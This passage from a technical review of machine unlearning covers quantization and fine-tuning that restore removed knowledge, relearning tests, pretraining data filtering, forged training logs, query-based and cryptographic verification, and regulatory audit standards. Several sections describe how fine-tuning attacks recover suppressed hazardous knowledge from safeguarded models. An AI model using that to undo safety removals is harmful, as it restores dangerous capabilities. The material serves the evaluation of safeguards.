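| Gradient ascent, with predictions on the retain set held steady | 13.0 | 75.6 |
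| Negative preference optimisation, with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |

At full precision, the gradient ascent model was within two points of the retrained one and would have looked like a success. After rounding to 4 bits, it could again reproduce much of the novels, while the retrained model hardly changed. Rounding adds no information about Harry Potter, so the text must still have been in the weights. At full precision, models trained with the methods that tried to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

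Changing the weights more can stop rounding from restoring removed knowledge, but it can also damage knowledge the model should keep. When Zhang and colleagues used a larger learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, the gradient ascent method scored about 16 both before and after rounding. But after rounding, the model scored only 35.5 on questions about the retain set, compared with 51.3 for the ordinary version of the method.

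Newer methods hold up better after rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting survives at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits. After 4-bit rounding, the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 5.8 for continuing the news articles, up 4.7 points, and its score on the novels stayed below 1. Developers now know about this test and can design for it, so passing it is weaker evidence than it was in 2024. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives a more general reason for the failures. Unlearning often works only in a narrow region around the final weights, and any small shift out of that region, including one caused by rounding, can bring the knowledge back.

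### Training a little more

Further training also shifts the weights, and it quickly restores removed knowledge. In experiments by Che and colleagues, 16 training steps on at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every removal method that had left the model usable. A single step recovered over 25 points for six of the eight methods. But the training text included biology papers, so in principle the model could have learned some of the answers from them.

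Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. It requires facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of unrelated historical events.

1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Divide them at random into five parts.
3. Train the unlearned model on four of the parts, 628 facts in total.
4. Ask it about the 157 facts in the fifth part.

Since the training facts don't reveal the test facts, any improvement beyond guessing must come from knowledge already in the weights. The experiments tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain-set penalty, and training on wrong answers, all on Llama 3 8B. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts divided by the original model's accuracy, after both are trained on the training facts. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method.

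Recovery rates were much lower for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. They were below 35% for gradient ascent and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Rates below 35% may mean that almost nothing was left, because if the original model scores 80% on four-way questions, a model that merely guesses has a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. Benchmarks like TOFU also teach their facts by fine-tuning, so a method that succeeds on them could still fail on knowledge from pretraining.

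The researchers also checked that the test can find knowledge that is still there. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, although the frozen layers still contained the information. Training on other birthdays brought that accuracy back to 83%. The test could still miss facts that remain hidden in separate places in the model, and it doesn't suit capabilities such as programming, which nobody can divide into independent parts.

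Ordinary training on harmless text can reverse unlearning. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget everything except a chosen domain, so that it can't comply with harmful requests. After the model was fine-tuned on 400 everyday instructions, attacks succeeded about 40% of the time, and the paper concludes that its method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds similar recovery and attributes it largely to harmless text whose syntax resembles that of the forgotten text. A customer who adapts an unlearned model to a new task could therefore restore the forgotten material by accident.

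Removed knowledge can return even when a method scores well on a benchmark. *BLADE* (2026) had the best overall result of eight methods on one TOFU test, but one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set weakened its forgetting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and warns that a model can seem to resist relearning because it has collapsed and no longer learns anything well. RMU, which hadn't collapsed, regained 27 points.

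### Comparing with a model that never knew

Any capable model can learn a subject through training. If an unlearned model gains 40 points after an hour of training on virology papers, the auditor needs to know how much a model that had never read about virology would gain from the same hour. If that model gained 38 points, the test would have found almost no remaining knowledge, but if it gained only 5, most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model before the training.

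This control is practical for fine-tuned facts. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the invented birthdays and trained it on four of the five parts. It scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, not far above guessing. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with the paper's method relearned TOFU's facts more slowly than models unlearned by gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, but still faster than a retrained model. Without the retrained model for comparison, the new method might have seemed to remove the facts completely.

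The control should have the same size and general ability as the unlearned model, and the auditor should train both the same way at several learning rates. For facts learned in pretraining, the control has to be a second model pretrained without them. Che and colleagues had no such version of Llama 3, and an outsider couldn't produce one.

### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues came closest to this control at a realistic scale. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a weaker filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents that the blocklist would have removed.

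They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers related to the filtered subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than unfiltered models with safeguards added after training. In a second test, the filtered models learned no more about biological threats from Wikipedia text on unrelated subjects. But circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting applied to the unfiltered model, quickly stopped working when that model was trained on the same text. The text could hardly have taught the model about biological threats, so the model must have kept that knowledge.

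Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens instead of whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless test case. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Matching the document-filtered model took about 1/30. They also found token filtering ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

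Filtering took less than 1% of the computation O'Brien and colleagues used for training. But the provider has to filter before pretraining, so removing something later still means training the whole model again. A filtered model also approximates a retrained one imperfectly, because filters miss some documents and discard others unrelated to the request. The unfiltered model in this study was only about 50% accurate on WMDP's biology questions, so it had much less knowledge to lose than Llama 3. The filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and none of the safeguards tested withstood such passages combined with fine-tuning.

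### Slow relearning as evidence

Rosati and colleagues dispute what the resistance of filtered models proves. A model's weights can be rewritten in many ways that leave its output for every prompt unchanged but alter how it responds to further training. Rosati and colleagues did this to the models of O'Brien and colleagues, without removing or adding any knowledge.

After 293 training updates on WMDP's biology questions, the unfiltered model was 68.9% accurate on the questions it trained on, and the filtered model was 58.5% accurate. Once rewritten, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model had the opposite effect, raising the typical number of updates it needed for 60% accuracy from 125 to 225. The filtered model in its original form needed 150. By this measure, the rewritten unfiltered model appeared to contain less dangerous knowledge than the original filtered model,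 even though it had been trained on all the dangerous documents and the filtered model on almost none.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may do little to make a model resist tampering. However, their runs were much shorter than the 10,000-step attack and covered only three random seeds, so the advantage of filtering might reappear in longer training. Their results also don't explain why the filtered models learned nothing relevant from the Wikipedia text while the circuit-breaking model recovered. Their objection to using relearning speed as proof is stronger. They prove that a model with no information about the target can still learn it in a single step, so neither fast nor slow relearning establishes whether the knowledge was removed.

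*DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining, in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and more than doubled their resistance to relearning compared with filtering alone. Because filtering alone already keeps a model from seeing the documents, the extra resistance must come from an obstacle to learning rather than from more complete removal.

This objection applies less to the test with independent facts, because that test depends on whether the model gives answers that the training didn't contain. But it could still miss knowledge if something hinders learning and the auditor stops too early. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model whose developers had protected it against fine-tuning. After searching more widely over learning rates and lengths of training, they recovered as much knowledge as they had from the original model.

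### When harder recovery is enough

Some methods make recovery harder. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage after unlearning. With Llama-3.2-3B, this stage reduced the recovery of TOFU's facts under both hostile and harmless fine-tuning, for every unlearning method compared. It caused little loss of other knowledge. The model had learned TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, so the result may not extend to facts learned in pretraining.

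Whether it is enough to make knowledge harder to recover depends on who might try to recover it and what they already have. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, a suppressed secret came back after one to three training steps on the secret itself, but not when the training text left it out. Anyone who can train on the secret already knows it, so recovering it this way does little additional harm. If the secret is a patient's phone number and the hospital keeps the weights private, suppression may protect her well enough. But the hospital couldn't truthfully tell her that the number is gone, because a classifier that read the model's internal vectors identified the suppressed secret every time.

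Dangerous knowledge is different because an attacker can train on published papers without knowing the answers in advance. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps do not take much computation, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that creating WMDP cost over $200,000. *TamperBench* (2026) collects fine-tuning attacks and defences in one framework, making it easier to compare how much effort different safeguards add for attackers.

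Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety. They ask developers to say whether a method is meant to remove information or make it harder to access. A provider that claims only to make access harder has to specify for whom, because knowledge that no known prompt can extract may be recoverable with 16 steps of training.

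## Can an outsider check a removal without trusting the provider?

Most of the tests so far assume that the provider gives the auditor the right model and truthful records. A provider that wants to avoid retraining has a reason to provide neither. The hospital could keep its old classifier, tell the patient that her forty images are gone, and show the auditor only evidence that the hospital chose.

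### Different data, the same weights

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights alone can't prove a removal, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. In the two-weight model, suppose two patients supplied identical records, (0, 1) with the label 1, and one asks for deletion. Long training brings b to 1 with one copy or two, so an auditor who sees b = 1 can't tell whether the hospital retrained.

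The records don't have to be identical. Each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, which doesn't identify the individual images. If σ² is the total variance of one example's gradient, the chance that the average over b random examples is more than t from its expected value is at most σ²/(bt²). With σ² = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 10,000, that chance is at most 1%. Two batches with no images in common therefore have average gradients within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time.

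This undermines one obvious way to prove retraining, in which the provider submits a log of the batch used at each step and the weights before and after it. The auditor would recompute the steps, allow a small tolerance because computers round differently, and check that no batch contains the patient's images. But the provider still has the log of the original run. If other images produce nearly the same steps, it can list those instead of hers, and the log will appear to describe a model trained without her images. When Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images, the recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶.

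"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a property of a procedure. A provider can claim at most that it ran a particular algorithm, and it has to give the auditor a way to check that claim. The definition from Bourtoule and colleagues already compares procedures, but an auditor usually receives a single model.

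Weights can still contain information about the patient's data even if other data could have produced the same weights. In the one-weight model, another person's record could also have led to +0.0005, yet that value still reveals the secret label.

### Forged logs in practice

Forging a log is difficult. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors left by known forgeries with those left by honest recomputation, using four networks trained on tables, images and text. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a coarser one. The distance of 10⁻⁶ in the earlier experiment is also larger than honest error. For a similar network trained on the same digits with the same batch size, honest errors were about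 10⁻⁸ on one graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ between two different ones.

Replacing a single image is easier because the rest of the batch hides the change. At some steps the error was only ten times the honest error, and in the coarser format the two sometimes matched, but at other steps it was nearly 100,000 times larger. The forger also has to succeed every time an image appears, which would be 1,200 times for the patient's forty images if the hospital trained for 30 passes. Forgeries are hardest to hide early in training, when the images still have large gradients.

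The auditor also has to choose an error tolerance, which is difficult without the provider's hardware. In one comparison, honest results from two processors differed by up to 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest provider, but a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would let a forger's errors be a hundred times larger. With the same hardware and software and deterministic settings, honest results did not differ at all, so the auditor could require an exact match.

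Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, explain why good substitutes are rare. They prove that, under mild conditions, the volume of data points whose gradient lies within t of a target shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2). Here d is the number of features and r depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of 10¹⁰. A forger would therefore have to construct unusual data, which a statistical test might detect. This doesn't conflict with the first result, which fixes the tolerance and lets the batches grow. But the new bound assumes the data are well spread out, so it is less reassuring for a dataset with many near-duplicates.

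Even if the log is honest, the auditor has to repeat the whole retraining run to check every step, and the hospital has to hand over all the remaining patients' X-rays.

### What an auditor learns from queries

An auditor who only sends inputs and reads the outputs avoids both of those problems. However, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a dishonest provider can pass output-based checks without removing anything. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for differential privacy in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*. If secure digital signatures exist, there are training algorithms with no privacy guarantee that no feasible query-based audit can distinguish from private ones.

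Some verifiers rely on planted test data. Before training, a user adds a trigger, such as a small mark, to some of her examples so that the model learns to associate it with a certain answer. After requesting deletion, she queries the model with marked inputs. If it still gives that answer, her examples probably still influence it. This test can expose a provider that ignored the request, but only if the user added the trigger before training, so it can't help the patient whose X-rays are already in the classifier. It also checks only for the trigger, not for what else the model learned from the user's examples.

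Outputs are more useful for checking a provider that skips some or all of the unlearning but doesn't fake its answers. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) represent such a provider as making only a fraction η of the honest update. If unlearning should change the weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, this provider stops at θ₀ + ηΔ. It is fully honest when η = 1 and does nothing when η = 0.

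In the audit game, a coin flip decides whether the provider makes the full update or only a fraction η of it. The auditor knows the forget set, sends T queries, receives outputs with random noise of standard deviation σ, and guesses which update the provider made. Let α be the chance of accepting a partial update and α′ the chance of rejecting a full one. While following these rules, the auditor may also try to infer whether another person's record is in the retain set. We measure how much the outputs help with this by β, the detection rate of the best membership guess minus its false-alarm rate.

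A query that tests the provider's honesty can also reveal whether a particular record is among those retained. Suppose the model y = θx is fitted to (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 6). The influence function estimates that deleting (1, 1) moves θ from 2.5 to 2.75, so a half-honest provider, which makes only half the update, stops at 2.625. On a query x, the outputs of the full and half updates differ by 0.125x. The estimated effect of (1, 2) on θ is 0.083, so its presence changes the output by 0.083x, two thirds as much. If the noise in each answer has σ = 1 and the auditor queries x = 10 sixteen times, the auditor can correctly judge the provider's honesty 99.4% of the time and the record's membership 95% of the time.

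With more weights, the two signals can come apart. Let G be the summed gradient of the forget set, g the gradient of the retained record, and q the gradient of the model's output on the query. Apart from their signs, and to first order, the two differences in output are

(1 − η) q · H⁻¹G for the missing part of the update, and q · H⁻¹g for the retained record.

The auditor's choice of query affects only q. If H⁻¹G and H⁻¹g point in similar directions, a query that responds strongly to one will usually respond to the other. From this, Tang and colleagues derive

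β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − error terms, with κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) × ‖g‖/‖G‖.

The number ρ, between −1 and 1, measures how well the two effects align, and the lengths ‖g‖ and ‖G‖ are adjusted for curvature. In the example, ρ = 1, η = 0.5 and g is a third of G, so κ is 2/3. If the number of queries and the noise stay fixed, the error terms vanish as the training set grows. An auditor who rarely misjudges the provider must then be able to learn something about any retained record with a sizeable κ.

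In a logistic regression on artificial data, most retained records were at little risk, with ρ close to zero, and most of the leakage fell on the few with a high κ. Larger forget sets also spread the risk, because κ fell in proportion to one over the square root of their size. For forget sets of up to a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues put β at no less than 0.2 × (1 − α − α′) for the most exposed record. If α and α′ are both 5%, β is at least 0.18, which raises the accuracy of a membership guess from 50% to 59%. Adding noise to the outputs doesn't improve this trade-off, because the auditor can make up for it with more queries.

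The proof requires a strongly convex loss and an update calculated with the influence function. It also assumes that the auditor chooses queries without regard to the retained record in question. Some queries could detect a partial update without responding to any retained record, but the auditor would need to know the retained records to design them. The audit can only distinguish a partial update from the full approximate one, so a provider may make the full update and pass even though its model is still far from a retrained one.

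Tang and colleagues then tested neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. They trained 128 networks on shopping records and 32 ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, and applied two approximate unlearning methods. To imitate a partially honest provider, they stopped each method after a fraction η of its passes. With more random queries, the auditor made fewer mistakes about the provider's honesty but also learned more about a retained record's membership. Ten queries were enough to recognise a provider that had run only a tenth of the passes (η = 0.1). More membership information leaked when the forget set came from a single class.

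These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the proof. More queries help with almost any inference about a model, so both abilities could improve together even if one didn't require the other. The practical risk depends on who performs the audit. A regulator bound by medical confidentiality could reasonably be allowed to learn a little about other patients, but a hospital that let anyone audit its classifier would be exposing that information to strangers.

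### Looking inside the model

An auditor can also examine the model's internals. A verifier called TruVRF compares the gradients on the forgotten data in the original and updated models. In the two-weight model, the gradient on the deleted record changes from 0 to −1 when b falls from 1 to 0. This check requires access to the weights, and it still depends partly on the outputs because a gradient depends on the output's error.

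Zhou and colleagues propose Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), which doesn't require the weights or any gradients. RUV runs each forgotten image through both models and compares the internal vectors with four measures:

- Activation route shift measures how much the set of active units changes.
- Representation shift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors.
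- Neighbourhood persistence gap measures how many of the image's nearest reference images change. If the image has ten neighbours before and ten after, with six in common, the score is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57.
- Manifold rank drop compares the image with its nearest reference images of a compatible class. It measures how far the image's similarity to them falls in rank relative to other images.

Retraining can change the internal vectors for every image, including retained images. RUV therefore takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained images and subtracts their average. When a request is to remove individual samples, these retained images come from the same classes as the forgotten ones.

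RUV then estimates how large a difference could arise by chance. It repeatedly shuffles which images count as forgotten and which as retained, recalculates the four differences each time, and expresses the real differences in standard deviations of the shuffled ones. It uses the second largest of these four values, so one unusual measure is not enough for the removal to pass. For example, if the values are 4.1, 2.9, 0.8 and 0.3, RUV uses 2.9 and accepts the removal if 2.9 is above a chosen high percentile of the shuffled results.

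Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on image classifiers for three datasets, with both exact and approximate unlearning. It was correct 98.9% of the time for requests to remove a whole class or person, and 94.9% for requests to remove individual samples. It also rejected more than 99% of the submissions they designed to pass output-based checks. But in the main experiments, the requests to remove individual samples covered 10% of the training images. RUV could be less accurate for forty X-rays among many thousands, because the averages would be noisier.

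RUV detects a change concentrated on the forget set, which is weaker evidence than showing that the updated model is equivalent to a retrained one. An update that changed the vectors of the patient's images far too much would pass, and one that removed only half of the images' influence might pass too. A correct removal could fail if her X-rays resemble thousands of others, because retraining would then change their vectors no more than those of the controls.

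RUV also requires both models to be loaded in a runtime that reports their internal vectors accurately. Zhou and colleagues assume such a runtime and don't address how to ensure that the submitted model is the one in use. If the hospital controls the runtime, the auditor still has to trust the hospital.

### Proving that an algorithm ran

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The hospital first makes a commitment, a short string computed from its data that hides the data but prevents the hospital from changing them later. A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the auditor that a statement about the committed data is true without revealing anything else. *ZKBoost* (2026) sets out three guarantees for such a proof of training:

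- An honest provider can always produce a valid proof.
- A provider that produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the committed model.
- The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply this to exact unlearning:

1. The hospital commits to its training data and its model.
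2. After a deletion request, it retrains without the patient's images and commits to the new model.
3. It proves that the new model results from running the stated training steps on the committed data with her images switched off.

A committed table of bits does the switching. The dataset never changes, so the hospital can't add new images unnoticed, and the table hides which images the hospital removed and how many. If the hospital chose its own batches, it could forge steps as in a false log, so Wang and colleagues use publicly verifiable randomness to select them. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, this reduces a forger's choice from about 3 × 10²³ possible batches to 103 in each pass. They prove that forgery becomes much less likely, but not that it becomes impossible.

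Such proofs take a lot of computation to produce. For one training step with 50 examples, on a network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, the proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to check. The time to produce it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 11 days, even for this tiny network. The checking time and the size of the proof, 192 bytes, stay the same regardless of the number of steps.

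Approximate updates involve far fewer calculations, so they are easier to prove. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) consider a company that distributes a model to people's phones, and each phone adapts the model to its owner. When the company wants certain data removed, the phone has to prove that it complied without revealing the owner's private model. The phone sets a published list of weights to zero and adjusts others with a closed-form formula based on the curvature of the loss. For a vision transformer, a type of image model, producing the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 gigabytes of memory, and the proof was about 400 megabytes. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten million times faster than verification based on retraining.

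Secure hardware is an alternative to these proofs. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can run a program and sign a statement about which program it ran. Tang and colleagues cite a protocol that uses one to verify unlearning. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation but must trust the maker of the processor and the security of its design.

Both approaches show that an algorithm ran without showing that it removes anything. The hospital could validly prove that it applied the influence function to the two-weight model, even though that update leaves b at 1. The proof in *ZK-APEX* likewise covers only the calculation, so Maheri and colleagues have to measure forgetting with separate experiments.

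A proof is stronger evidence of removal if the algorithm also has a statistical certificate. For strongly convex models, checking the result can take less work than producing it, because a small gradient at the final weights shows that they are close to the minimum, however the provider found them. Bell and colleagues use this to verify that a provider trained a model with differential privacy. For logistic regression on a dataset the size of the standard handwritten-digit dataset, verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier method. They also extend the technique to certified unlearning of such models.

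A proof covers only the data and model the provider committed to. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifiable computation can show which data a calculation used, but not where those data came from. A provider could use its knowledge of the original run to choose substitute data for the new run. A proof about one committed model also doesn't rule out that the provider kept a copy of the old model, so the auditor needs separate evidence of which model answers the public's queries.

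Even sound cryptography can certify a property that doesn't hold in use. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines certificates for properties such as accuracy and fairness. Most existing security definitions cover a model's behaviour only on a fixed audit dataset, and a provider can exploit this by engineering its training data. In one demonstration, a model certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data was less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same distribution. The paper proposes stricter definitions and a protocol template that provably meets them.

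Removal claims could have the same problem, although their work isn't about unlearning. A provider might prove that its model fails every question on a fixed list about a supposedly deleted fact. That proof could be valid even if the model still answered reworded versions of those questions correctly.

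## What should an auditor demand before accepting a removal claim?

European and American authorities can order a provider to delete personal data or a whole model. They have given much less guidance on how to check that the data's influence is gone from the weights, so auditors have to decide what evidence is enough.

### What authorities require

Article 17 of the GDPR lets a person demand that an organisation erase data about them "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use. The article makes exceptions for public health and for research that erasure would seriously impair, so a hospital might lawfully refuse our patient's request. Article 24 requires the organisation to be able to show that it complies with the GDPR. Neither article mentions trained models or specifies how to test for erasure.

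In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), through which national GDPR authorities coordinate, explains when those authorities may treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be "insignificant" against all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and its list of relevant evidence, such as test results and the use of differential privacy, is neither complete nor binding. If an authority can't confirm that a provider's measures worked, it may conclude that the provider failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

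Anonymity and removal are different standards. The hospital could remove one patient's images perfectly by retraining without them, but the new classifier might still leak another patient's images. An updated classifier could also keep a faint statistical trace of the first patient's images that no realistic attacker could use to learn about her. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible response when someone reports that a model has reproduced their data, but doesn't explain how to prove that the unlearning worked.

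The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has avoided having to verify removal by ordering companies to delete whole models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used face recognition on its users' pictures. Its settlement required it to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users (Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the aim was to make the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (World Privacy Forum, *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*). A later order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images of its customers and any algorithms developed from them (EPIC, *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*).

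The words "in whole or in part" mean that nobody has to measure how much influence remains. On a plain reading, a company under such an order couldn't keep its model by showing that an approximate update had removed 95% of the data's effect. A model fine-tuned from the old weights would still be partly developed from the data, unlike one retrained from scratch without it. The company would have to prove that it deleted every copy and that no new model started from the old one.

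None of these rules or deletion terms sets a technical standard of proof, such as a maximum ε or a required recovery test. Xue and colleagues found no standard framework for verification in the research literature either. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that policymakers, including the EDPB, are investigating how to include unlearning in their rules.

### How many inspections are worthwhile?

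Lin and colleagues model an audit as a game. The provider chooses ε, and a smaller value means more complete removal but a less accurate model. The provider's loss from unlearning is Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the data to remove and G depends on the model. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, m, and each inspection costs c. If any inspection finds a problem, the provider pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a required standard.

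They assume that one inspection misses incomplete removal with probability e^(−ε), so m inspections detect it with probability 1 − e^(−mε). For a given ε above c/p, the auditor's expected fines minus costs are highest at

m = (1/ε) ln(pε/c).

Below c/p, inspections cost more than they bring in. If the fine is 100 times the cost of an inspection, the formula gives these values:

| Provider's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of detection |
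|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 35 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 90% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 99.8% |

The number of inspections rises with ε and then falls, because very incomplete removal is easy to detect. Surprisingly, the auditor may therefore do best by inspecting less when more people request deletion, since full compliance then damages the model more and the provider chooses a larger ε. Lin and colleagues also prove that auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor announces the level of inspection in advance, because the announcement can influence the provider's choice.

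The detection formula is the weak point because e^(−ε) is the lowest possible chance of a miss, which only an ideal test would reach. The 2026 audit of certified methods recovered less than a third of a certified ε of 5, even on simple convex problems. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that repeated tests on one model may make the same errors, in which case extra inspections improve detection less than the formula predicts.

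False alarms are also a problem, though the main analysis treats them as negligible. If each test wrongly flags 5% of properly retrained models and the tests are independent, a provider that retrained honestly would fail at least one of 14 tests about half the time. In this model, a single failure brings a fine. An auditor therefore has to fix the number of tests and the threshold for failure before seeing any results.

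### Eight demands

There is no official standard, but an auditor could reasonably make the following demands. The table separates what published results support from what is only inferred.

| Demand | Supported by published results | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A precise claim and threat model | One model can meet one definition of removal and fail another | How to word the claim |
| Controls with known answers | Scores can mislead without a model that never had the data | Small controls are informative about a large model |
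| Results for each record | Averages can hide exposed records | How many exposed records are too many |
| Recovery tests with a stated budget | Stronger attacks recover more | The auditor should choose some tests after the update is final |
| A value or "unknown" for each certificate assumption | A certified method can fail when an assumption is false | The format of the list |
| Effects on retained data | Unlearning can damage or expose it | How much harm to accept |
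| Records of training and the update | The final weights alone can't prove removal | The records should include discarded attempts |
| New checks after later changes | Rounding, fine-tuning and later requests can undo a removal | Who should keep the test data |

### The claim and its controls

"Your data is no longer in our model" is too vague to test. A testable claim for our patient might be "Nobody who can send 10,000 images to the classifier we have used since 1 March can recognise her forty X-rays as training data more easily than they could with a classifier retrained without those X-rays." This specifies the data, the model, the comparison and the attacker.

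A threat model describes the attacker's access, knowledge and effort. It should cover whether the attacker has the weights, and whether they kept outputs from the old model, since these can reveal even an exact removal. The EDPB accepts that a model open to the public may need stricter testing than one that only employees can use. It also expects providers to consider people who gain access unintentionally.

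The auditor then runs every test on two control models. Each test has to detect the patient's X-rays in the original model, because they certainly influenced it. If a test can't, then finding no trace of them after the update isn't evidence that they were removed. The other control is a model retrained without the X-rays, which has to pass. If it fails, the test is detecting something else, such as an unusual disease that makes the withdrawn X-rays look different from the comparison images.

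If full retraining takes too much computation, the hospital can train smaller classifiers with and without the images. The provider of a language model can fine-tune two copies, one with invented facts and one without. These controls show that a test can work, but not that it works equally well on the full model. In the experiments with invented birthdays, facts from fine-tuning were easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so a fine-tuned control could overstate how well an unlearning method works.

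### Results for each person

The EDPB's standard applies to every person in the training data, so a good average over the forget set isn't enough. The auditor should ask for each record's result across many models, and for how many records exceed a limit fixed in advance. The limit has to account for how many records are tested, because some will look exposed by chance.

The hospital should also test a sample of the retained images before and after the update. Hayes and colleagues point out that a model may have trained on a record and kept it, trained on it and unlearned it, or never seen it. Most evaluations compare only the last two cases, but unlearning can make retained images easier to recognise. The hospital should also report accuracy separately for each diagnosis, because a small overall drop could fall mostly on patients with a rare disease. For an edited language model, the equivalent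 check is to test facts closely related to the deleted one.

### Recovery tests and certificates

A provider's claim that it could not recover a fact is informative only if the provider also reports how hard it tried. For prompts, this includes the number of wordings, languages, sampled answers and guesses. For attacks on the weights, it includes the rounding used, the training data, the number of steps and the range of learning rates. Every prompt on a list can fail to recover the fact, even though 16 steps of fine-tuning would recover it. The EDPB likewise warns that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

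The auditor should choose some of the tests after the provider has delivered the final weights. Otherwise the provider can adjust the update until it passes, as developers can now do with the rounding test.

A provider with a certificate should list every assumption of the proof and give a measured or proven value for each, or write "unknown". The hospital can complete this list if it retrained only the last layer of a public network. For a whole deep network, the entry for minimum curvature would usually be "unknown" or "false". One such entry voids the guarantee if the proof depends on it, as with the Hessian-based method that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited.

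The list should also cover conditions unrelated to the loss, such as a complete forget set and, where the proof requires it, deletion requests that don't depend on earlier versions of the model. The provider should report δ along with ε, as well as the reference model used in the proof and the updated model's accuracy.

### Records and later changes

The EDPB suggests that authorities check who tested a model, when, how and with what results, along with the threat model behind the provider's precautions. For a removal claim, the auditor also needs the training data, its order, the random seeds, the code, the hardware and the saved weights. Without these, nobody can repeat the original stages of training or check a log step by step. Cryptographic commitments to the old and new models would let the auditor confirm later that nobody had swapped either for a different model.

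The records should include updates that the provider tried and discarded. In the classifier experiments, one image that was usually recognisable escaped detection in 10 of 100 unlearning runs. At that rate, a provider that repeated the update 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one such run (1 − 0.9²⁰). It could then present the model from that run and delete the others.

Later changes can undo a removal that was adequate when the auditor tested it, so the provider should repeat the tests after compressing the model, fine-tuning it or processing another deletion request. But the tests require the X-rays that the hospital has promised to erase. The patient or an independent auditor could keep them instead. Article 17's exception for data needed in legal claims might cover some of these copies, but it would be risky to assume that it covers all of them.

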